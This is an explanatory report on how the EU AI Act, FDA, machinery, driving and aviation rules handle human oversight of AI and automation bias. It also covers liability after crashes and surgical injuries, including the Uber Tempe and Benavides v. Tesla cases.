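Article 14 of the AI Act binds the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The provider must design any system the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
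- remain aware that people tend to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider may do less for a simple tool. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The maker of a surgical overlay could make the colours disappear when the software's confidence is low, or instruct surgeons to confirm the anatomy themselves. A safe stop is much harder to provide for a robot that is holding an artery closed than for an overlay, which a surgeon can switch off.

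The clause on overreliance, which it calls automation bias, requires the provider only to help people stay aware of the tendency, not to show that they resist it. A provider might therefore satisfy the clause with a warning that changes nobody's behaviour. The students in Skitka's study knew their aid could be wrong and followed it anyway, and training in AI did not fully protect physicians from a chatbot's errors.

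Article 14 could be read more strictly, because it also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". An authority could argue that oversight isn't effective if users accept most of the system's errors. The Act also covers foreseeable misuse. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, which includes use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". Decades of experiments make overreliance foreseeable, so a provider would struggle to dismiss it as the user's fault. But Article 14 doesn't define effective oversight or set a minimum share of errors that people must catch.

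In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the effects of writing a psychological concept into law. They consider the awareness duty hard to enforce, and an inspector would indeed have trouble proving that a surgeon was unaware of automation bias when she made a cut. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

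The Act's most concrete oversight procedure applies to AI that identifies people remotely, for instance from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. The Act does not require this check for dangerous work, such as setting a drug dose or making a surgical incision.

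### What hospitals and employers must do

Article 26 binds the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a factory. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
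- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if its use may present a risk
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace

Authority matters because a nurse cannot really oversee a system if her hospital disciplines staff for overriding it. Support could include time, although Article 26 does not mention workload. A hospital could train a radiologist properly and still give her more AI suggestions than she has time to check. She could argue that she lacks the necessary support, but the hospital could reply that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources.

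The duty to report incidents covers harm that the AI causes indirectly, so it can apply when a surgeon follows a wrong label from the AI and injures a patient. But someone still has to connect the injury with the label, and a surgeon who believes she made an ordinary mistake may never report it as an AI incident.

The EU also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Deployers and providers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent.

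### Which products the rules cover, and from when

The EU changed the timetable for Articles 14 and 26 in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), the articles apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are certain regulated products or parts of them.

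The AI Act lists the product laws in an annex with two sections. For products in Section A, the Act applies alongside the product's own law. For those in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and these do not include Article 14 or Article 26. Cars and aircraft have been in Section B from the start. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B and left medical devices in Section A.

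| System | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patient triage, or safety components in water, gas and electricity supply | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need an outside body's approval | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | No, but new machinery requirements must reflect Article 14 | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | No, but future sector rules must take Article 14 into account | None set |

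A company that sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting these duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

The rules for medical devices could change before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving them to Section B in a revision of medical device law. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that AI devices would then no longer have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, although the Commission could write specific rules for them later. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to a similar amendment during the Omnibus negotiations because devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the obligations that go with it.

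Manufacturers reasonably complain about doing the same paperwork twice. MedTech Europe, which represents them, reports that Parliament had supported a single set of requirements but that the member states wanted parallel ones and prevailed. MedTech Europe now sees the revision of device law as its main route to change. Parliament and the member states decide jointly on the proposed revision (European Parliament, 2025).

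The Commission can also relax some duties without moving medical devices. By August 2027, it must specify where the law for a type of product already gives equal protection and can replace parts of the AI Act. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital could still have to assign a competent overseer to a device whose maker no longer had to follow Article 14.

Some dangerous uses of AI may not count as high-risk, such as the adviser that told a chemical plant operator that an alarm was probably false. The Act doesn't list chemical plants as critical infrastructure, so the adviser would probably be high-risk only as a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment. The text on EUR-Lex excludes software used only for non-safety tasks, such as convenience or optimisation, unless its failure would endanger people. The adviser's maker might argue that a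 wrong answer endangers nobody because the operator is supposed to check it. If regulators accepted that argument, the adviser would be exempt from the rules meant to ensure that operators can catch its errors.

### The FDA and software that doctors can check

United States law already contains an exemption based on that assumption. Under a law Congress passed in 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a professional's decision, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

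The last condition covers what clinicians are able to do, not whether they do it. In the intensive care simulation by Festor and colleagues, physicians did not look more at the AI's explanations when its recommendation was unsafe. In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support, the FDA named automation bias as a particular concern in urgent decisions. It revised the guidance in January 2026 and became more permissive towards some software that gives only a single recommendation.

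Software that does count as a device faces more scrutiny. Most AI devices reach the US market through a procedure in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. For devices where a user's mistake could cause serious harm, FDA guidance from 2016 recommends observing at least 15 people from each group of users as they perform the critical tasks. This test is better at finding confusing buttons than rare errors of judgement. Even if none of the 15 people makes a particular mistake, its true rate could be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence). The guidance also predates most medical AI and does not specifically call for tests in which the AI's output is wrong.

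Rules for some radiology software come closer to testing the person and the system together. Makers of certain programs that find or assess suspected lesions must show that the software improves the performance of clinicians who read the scans. This is more informative than the software's accuracy alone, but an average improvement can hide overreliance, as it did among the students in Skitka's study.

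Once a device is on the market, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also discusses plans for monitoring performance in use. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes how a manufacturer can get approval in advance for a plan to retrain its model, then make the planned changes without a new submission. This helps manufacturers fix faults quickly, but surgeons may end up using a different model from the one they learned to trust.

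Hashimoto and colleagues note that designers of surgical AI assume the surgeon will oversee it critically, but that cognitive biases can defeat this oversight. They add that regulators have not evaluated general-purpose chatbots for clinical decision support. A doctor who asks one for advice is therefore using a tool outside regulatory review.

### What recalls reveal about premarket review

Lee and colleagues (2025), in a study in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined recalls of AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised. Of 950 devices, 60 were recalled a total of 182 times, most commonly for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalled devices had often reached the market without reported clinical validation.

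The study shows that some faults got through premarket review and surfaced soon afterwards. Clinical testing might well have caught some of them. But the study can't show how many, because devices with and without clinical validation differ in other ways, such as how many hospitals use them and how closely their makers look for faults.

The 43% figure also needs careful interpretation because it is a share of recalls, not of devices. New devices can only have early recalls. If half of a group of devices have been on sale for one year and half for three, and the risk of a recall never changes, half of their recalls will still come within a year of authorisation. An early peak in recalls would be stronger evidence of weak review if it remained after accounting for how long each device had been on sale.

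In the US, a recall can consist of a software correction while the device stays in use, so a recall does not necessarily mean that someone was injured. Recall counts also do not measure overreliance, because if clinicians accept a device's wrong outputs without noticing, nobody reports the fault and the maker has less reason to recall the device. A low count could mean that a device is safe or that its users trust it too much to find its mistakes.

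### Machinery: design before warnings

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. It requires manufacturers to follow a long-standing order of priority in safety engineering: first remove hazards through design, then protect people from those that remain, and only then warn users about what is left. A company could not just warn users about overreliance if it could reasonably have designed the danger out.

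The Regulation has special rules for safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour. An outside body must assess these components, and their control systems must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and space. The machinery must also record data on its safety decisions, and people must be able to correct it at all times. These rules limit what the machine can do if nobody is watching, but they do not require the manufacturer to measure how often operators notice the machine's errors.

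The Omnibus requires the Commission to add rules for high-risk AI in machinery that reflect Article 14 and the AI Act's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The list omits Article 26, so machinery law need not include that article's requirement for an overseer with authority and support. The omission is understandable, because machinery law binds manufacturers, while employers have separate duties to train workers on their equipment. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that how well the new arrangement works will depend on the precise rules the Commission writes.

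### Driver assistance: monitoring the driver

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers partial driving automation. Countries that apply it, including EU members, require approval before a manufacturer sells such a system. The system must monitor whether the driver is engaged, warn a driver who isn't, escalate the warnings, and stop the car if the driver does not respond. The manufacturer must not exaggerate what the system can do.

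Approval involves tests on tracks and public roads and an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes. The manufacturer must then monitor the system in use and report safety-critical events to the authority. These requirements go beyond instructions and warnings, but the regulation sets no minimum share of ordinary drivers who must notice a failure and take over in time. A car might give every required warning and still have a driver who, like the one in San Antonio, looks up just long enough to avoid the next alarm.

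The United States has no equivalent standard. Manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, none of which specifically governs partial driving automation. NHTSA can require crash reports, investigate defects and seek recalls, so it mostly acts after a problem appears on the road. The driver-monitoring requirement that the NTSB recommended after the 2024 Ford crashes would bring US rules closer to the UN approach.

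Neither approach gives private drivers duties like those in Article 26. Even if the AI Act applied to cars in full, someone driving for personal purposes would not count as a deployer. A private driver also has no employer to provide training or limit workload, as a hospital can for its staff, so managing the driver's attention is left to the driver and the car's systems.

### Aviation: testing pilots with the equipment

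Aviation has the strongest tradition of testing people and equipment together. European certification rules for large aircraft require that trained crews can do their tasks safely with the cockpit equipment and manage the errors they are likely to make. Manufacturers show this partly by having pilots fly realistic scenarios in simulators.

Such tests protect people only if they include the failures that people will face in practice. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly if MCAS, the function involved in the two 737 MAX crashes, wrongly pushed the nose down. The NTSB found in 2019 that the simulator tests had not reproduced the faulty sensor reading that set off MCAS or the many alerts that came with it, so the pilots in the tests faced an easier problem than the crews who died.

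The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover machine-learning systems that assist people or work with them as a team. The proposals grew out of a 2024 concept paper in which EASA asked applicants to assess how people would interact with the system, plan how to collect safety data in use, and assess the risk of deskilling and reduce it through training. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not mention deskilling.

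EASA's proposals are not binding until they become rules. The Omnibus gives them some legal weight because it amends EU aviation law so that the requirements around Article 14 "shall be taken into account" in future rules on AI safety components. Regulators can take a requirement into account without copying it, so they may keep aviation's more demanding tests but don't have to.

### Green's argument that oversight rules can do harm

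All of these regimes depend to some degree on a person who can catch the system's errors. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that such dependence can make things worse. His argument has four steps:

1. Policymakers permit a risky or flawed algorithm on the condition that people oversee it.
2. People generally can't do what the policies ask. They follow wrong advice and reject right advice, and neither training nor explanations reliably solve this.
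3. The condition therefore makes a flawed system look acceptable without making it safe.
4. When the system causes harm, blame falls on the person at the end of the process rather than on those who chose or built it.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and give evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which could no longer just name a supervisor and assume that she will succeed.

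*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, quotes an interviewee who complains that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea".

The second step can be challenged in dangerous work. Green wrote about government decisions, such as whether to detain a defendant, where it can be hard to tell afterwards which decision was right. A surgeon usually finds out whether she cut the wrong duct, and a pilot usually finds out whether the aircraft stalled, so people can learn from feedback and testers can measure their performance. The physicians in the intensive care simulation stopped most of the unsafe recommendations. This shows that people's ability to oversee a system depends on the task and has to be measured, but it doesn't refute Green, because the errors were unusually obvious.

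Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that Article 14 is only one safeguard. Providers must separately manage risks and make their systems accurate and robust, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain. A provider therefore can't legally excuse an unsafe system merely by adding a supervisor, but in practice it may still count the supervisor as a reason why a risk is acceptable. Green's objection then applies to that part of its safety case, just as it would to an engineer who counted an operator as a protection layer without checking that the operator was independent.

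Other researchers accept that overseers are fallible and try to design oversight with that in mind. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) proposes checks on the overseers themselves, such as collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that overseers need the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions and suitable intentions. Regulators could turn those conditions into tests, an approach close to Green's proposal.

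People who miss a system's individual errors may still notice a pattern of errors and withdraw the system, so the power to stop it is worth keeping. Green's argument is strongest against rules that treat the right to override a system as evidence that people will use that right correctly.

### One overlay under each set of rules

Suppose a company makes software that colours tissue green or red during gallbladder removal, and wants to sell it in the EU and the US. The company's tests show that 95% of the colours are correct, and it expects surgeons to catch the errors.

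In the EU, the overlay would almost certainly need an outside body's approval as a medical device, which would also make it high-risk under the AI Act. From August 2028, the company would have to document how surgeons can understand, question and switch off the colours. EU device law would separately require clinical evidence, measures to reduce user error, and monitoring after sale. In the US, the overlay would not qualify for the exemption for software that doctors can check, because it analyses medical images. A medical regulator could also adopt requirements from the rules for machinery, cars and aircraft, though those rules would not themselves cover the overlay.

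| Rules | Do they cover the overlay? | What they would require to show that surgeons catch its errors |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, from August 2028 | Documented oversight measures, but no minimum share of errors caught |
| FDA device review | Yes | Probably tests with users, and possibly a comparison of surgeons with and without the overlay |
| EU machinery rules | No | Design changes before warnings, such as showing no colour where the software is unsure |
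| UN Regulation 171 | No | Monitoring of the user's attention and reports of serious events |
| European aviation rules | No | Realistic simulations with trained users, including likely errors |

The company could probably satisfy the AI Act's wording with good instructions, a training course and an off switch. None of these would show whether its surgeons accept most wrong suggestions, as those in the still-frame experiment did.

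A regulator could test whether surgeons catch the AI's errors by requiring a simulator study with planted errors. If surgeons had to catch at least 80% of wrong colours, they would need to catch 88 of 100 independent planted errors for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach 80%. The surgeons in the still-frame experiment caught about 39%. The regulator would also need to limit how many correct colours surgeons reject, or the company could pass by recruiting people who distrust the AI's colours in general.

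Article 14 does not prevent an authority from treating such a study as the proof of effective oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards draw on research into automation bias, which could make such evidence a normal expectation. Even then, a company that sold its first overlay to a private hospital in July 2028 could keep selling the same design without providing that evidence.

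## Who answers for the harm, and what evidence survives

If such an overlay shows the wrong colour and a surgeon following it cuts a patient's bile duct, the rules on oversight do not settle who pays for the injury. Years later, a court may have to decide what the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer each did wrong. Each can blame the other two, and the court's decision often depends on records that only one of them holds.

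### What an injured person has to prove

The details differ between countries, but the claims usually take these forms:

| Claim against | What the claimant must show | Example with the overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, such as a surgeon or driver | The operator took less care than a reasonable person in that role would have, and this caused the injury | The surgeon cut without confirming the anatomy |
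| Employer or hospital | An employee was negligent at work, or the organisation itself was careless in choosing equipment, training staff or setting workloads, and this caused the injury | The hospital kept using the overlay after staff reported wrong colours |
| Manufacturer | The product had a defective design or inadequate warnings, and this caused the injury; in many places the claimant need not prove carelessness | The overlay coloured inflamed tissue green when the software could not identify it |

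Several of them can be liable for the same injury. Causation is often the hardest part to prove, because the claimant must show that the injury would probably not have happened without the fault. If the surgeon would have cut in the same place anyway, the overlay's error did not cause the injury. She may not know whether she would have, since people can follow advice without noticing its influence.

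In the United States, an injured plant worker can usually claim compensation without proving fault but cannot sue the employer, so any lawsuit is likely to be against the company that made the equipment.

Criminal cases are harder to bring because prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. They can more easily prove what one person did in a few seconds than trace an accident to decisions that many people in a company made over several years.

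### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the person nearest it can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close the valve. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had acted on a misleading display. Elish also discusses Air France 447, where public attention centred on the pilots' mistakes.

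Her idea of a moral crumple zone applies only if the person had limited control and received more blame than that control justified. A driver who could easily have prevented a crash does not qualify just because people blame him. Applying the idea fairly requires establishing what the person could have done and what others did to make the accident more likely.

### Tempe: one operator and a test car

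On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over if the system failed. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructed the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
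|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It kept changing its classification and discarding her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path |
| 1.2 | It recognised the danger but held back its response for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent braking for false alarms |
| 0.2 | It started to slow the car and sounded an alert |
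| 0.02 | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

Uber's engineers had not designed the system to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had also turned off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking system on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

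Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that she had been watching her phone and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak assessment of risks, poor supervision of operators and failure to address their complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It recorded the operators on camera but rarely checked the footage. Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed, as did Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, probably while impaired by drugs.

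Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. A county attorney announced in 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash for an undisclosed sum.

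Elish's idea only partly fits this outcome. Vasquez had enough control to deserve some of the blame, because she could have looked up. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, left her to do it alone, and relied on her to make up for safeguards it had turned off. The prosecution dealt with six seconds of her behaviour but not those decisions. Uber paid a settlement, but no trial examined how it had run the tests.

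### Benavides v. Tesla: the crash

A jury examined a manufacturer's decisions in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The case was the first of its kind in which the victim was a third party, according to Marquette University Law School's commentary *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), which decided which claims could go to trial, describes a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged on a two-lane road. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and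 Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

McGee had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He also accepted that he was responsible for stopping at signs and that the car could not drive itself.

The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not brake or sound a warning about them. About a minute before the crash, it had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while the driver was overriding it. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before impact and displayed another alert. The car was then about 46 metres from the point of impact, and would have covered nearly all of that distance before a driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond could act.

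McGee had a record of ignoring Autopilot's warnings. In three months, the car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, put the car in park and then back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. The car had already locked him out once on his final drive that day, and he was one chime away from another lockout when he crashed.

### Whether misuse is also a design matter

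Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause. It said that he knew he had to watch the road, that he was holding the accelerator down, and that drivers without Autopilot also drop phones and run that stop sign. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that he might have done the same in a car without Autopilot.

The plaintiffs replied that his carelessness was a predictable result of Tesla's design. Under Florida law, a claimant can establish a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a reasonably foreseeable use, or that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The manufacturer does not have to make a product that nobody can misuse.

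Under this law, if a manufacturer can foresee that drivers will stop watching the road, it must design the product to be reasonably safe when they do. Tesla's manual said Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a county road. Tesla also recorded his repeated lockouts but did little to restrict him. One of the plaintiffs' experts said Tesla could have disabled Autopilot's steering for a week after three lockouts.

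The judge decided that a jury could find both McGee and Tesla responsible, because an injury can have more than one substantial cause. McGee's admission of responsibility did not prove that he understood the system's limits. He had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and a captain who knows he is responsible for a flight can still expect the copilot to step in.

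Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn drivers about the danger of not watching the road, because that danger was obvious. The judge thought that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that this might not be obvious to a consumer who had heard Tesla's claims about Autopilot. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. That is 7%, which would be 7,000 people among 100,000 owners if they answered the same way.

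### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the compensatory damages against Tesla were $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Angulo's amount is 33% of the $70 million the jury assessed for his injuries. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million.

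In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It said the plaintiffs had not identified any car with all three features they wanted: limits on where Autopilot worked, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.

This is a good answer to the claim about braking, especially because McGee was pressing the accelerator. It is a less convincing answer to the claim about limiting where the system could be used, because the plaintiffs had evidence that General Motors already kept its Super Cruise system off roads it was not designed for. Such a limit could have helped without stopping the car. If McGee had needed to steer, he might not have reached for the phone. But nobody can know that, and Tesla called the experts' opinions on what he would have done speculation.

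Judge Bloom refused Tesla's request in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she found that Tesla had raised no new arguments and that the evidence more than supported the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Punitive damages are a separate issue in the appeal. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that they have no legal basis because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. Counting only Tesla's share of those damages would reduce the punitive award to about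 $128 million. Tesla could therefore win a large reduction even if the court agreed that Autopilot was defective.

The two sides also disagree about how the verdict would affect safety. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that manufacturers will abandon safety features if juries punish them for not adding more. It warns that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for hazards that are not there, a trade-off Ford also cited after the San Antonio crash. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products, as Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*.

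The Chamber's concern is reasonable, because a company could avoid this kind of lawsuit by not offering automated steering. The company could also reduce its risk by offering the feature only on suitable roads and suspending it for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings. Its choice would depend on how much these safeguards cost and how many customers it would lose by adding them.

The plaintiffs argued in their September 2026 answer that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot's reputation misled McGee and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict in November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

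McGee does not fit Elish's description well. He had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, and the jury assigned him most of the responsibility but also held Tesla partly responsible. If Tesla wins on its argument that he was the sole cause, manufacturers will find it easier to make drivers alone pay for harm caused by foreseeable inattention.

### The surgeon's double exposure

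Surgeons can be sued for following bad AI advice or for ignoring good AI advice, as Hashimoto and colleagues explain in their 2026 white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons. The legal test in both cases is the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent surgeon would have done in the same situation.

If the overlay wrongly colours the common bile duct green and the surgeon cuts it, she can be liable if a competent surgeon would have recognised the mistake. Courts have held doctors responsible when they relied on faulty diagnostic software, because the courts expected them to verify critical information themselves. If the overlay correctly colours the duct red but she thinks it is wrong and cuts, the patient's lawyer can play the recording and ask why she ignored the warning.

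Refusing the AI's advice is not a safe legal strategy. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey of the public suggesting that clinicians who reject an AI's advice to depart from standard care are no safer from blame if the patient is harmed. They also note that courts have decided few cases on surgical AI, so surgeons have little legal guidance.

Records of rejected advice could make this worse. The still-frame figures implied that most of the suggestions surgeons reject from an accurate system are correct, so most of a surgeon's overrides would look like errors afterwards, even if they were well reasoned and harmed nobody. She might then agree with the software when she is unsure, like a radiologist whose rejected results stay on file. A hospital could reduce this pressure by letting surgeons record a short reason for each override and by treating reasonable overrides as good practice.

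The white paper assigns duties to hospitals and developers as well:

- Hospitals should check that a system suits their patients, train and certify its users, install updates, audit its performance and withdraw it if it performs badly.
- Developers should test the system on suitable data, warn users about its known limits and build in barriers against using it on the wrong kind of patient.

A hospital that fails in these duties may be negligent. A developer may be liable for a defective design or a missing warning, as patients allege in the TruDi lawsuits. But developers can use contracts to disclaim liability or make the hospital cover their losses, so the party that pays may be unable to fix the software. These contracts usually can't remove the patient's right to sue, because the patient never agreed to them.

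Hashimoto and colleagues also suggest that a surgeon who lacks formal certification for an AI tool and does not tell the patient might breach the duty to obtain informed consent, even if she operates competently. Certification would give surgeons a clear standard to meet. It would protect patients only if it tested whether surgeons catch the system's errors, but the paper leaves the content of the training to hospitals and specialist societies.

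### Britain: the company answers while the car drives itself

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for how a self-driving car drives from the person in the driver's seat to a company, the authorised self-driving entity. The government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can drive safely enough without anyone monitoring it. While the feature is on, the person in the seat is the "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving that result from the way the car drives.

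That person still has some duties, such as having insurance. The car can signal them to take over, and if they do not do so within the time allowed, they become responsible for the driving again. The company must still design the car to deal safely with a user who does not respond. Under an earlier law from 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that is driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, which may be the manufacturer.

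The Act would not have changed the legal position of either Vasquez or McGee. It counts a car as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, and both were supposed to be monitoring their cars. Drivers using partial driving automation therefore remain fully responsible. The Act may help them indirectly by making it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it drives itself.

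Companies also commit an offence if they give the government false safety information or withhold information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies as a result. The government aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody has tested these rules in court.

### The EU: easier claims against manufacturers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to claim against manufacturers, but doesn't change the duties of drivers or surgeons. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there could not enforce the directive directly against a company, because directives bind states rather than private parties.

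The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether a product is defective, so a manufacturer cannot dismiss overreliance just by forbidding it in the manual. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects in software updates it controls.

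Some of its rules deal with the difficulty of proving what complex software did. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove these presumptions.

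The directive treats shared fault differently than the Florida verdict did. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer owes the injured person the full amount and can then try to recover a share from the third party. Under that rule, Angulo could have claimed all of his compensation from Tesla instead of 33%. A patient injured when a surgeon followed a wrong overlay could likewise claim the full amount from the overlay's maker. But if the injured person is the one who over-relied, such as a driver who hits a barrier, the court can reduce or refuse compensation for their own fault.

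In most cases, a manufacturer can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the country has removed that defence. The directive does not cover claims against a hospital for poor training or excessive workloads. The Commission proposed a companion law to make fault-based claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

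| | UK Automated Vehicles Act | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Main change | Protects the user from prosecution while the car drives itself | Makes it easier for injured people to get compensation from manufacturers |
| Partial driving automation | The driver stays responsible | A defective system can make the manufacturer liable, even if the driver was careless |
| Surgical and industrial AI | Not covered | Covered |

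The British approach suits systems that can work without a supervisor. For systems that still need one, the directive does more to hold manufacturers responsible for overreliance they could have foreseen.

### What an investigation needs

None of these laws works well if nobody can reconstruct what happened. An investigator of the bile duct injury would need:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
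| Software version and settings | Whether the fault was in the version that surgeons had trained on or came with an update |
| Inputs | Whether smoke or blood obscured the camera's view |
| What the screen displayed | Whether the surgeon saw green, red or nothing |
| Alerts | Whether the software warned that it was unsure |
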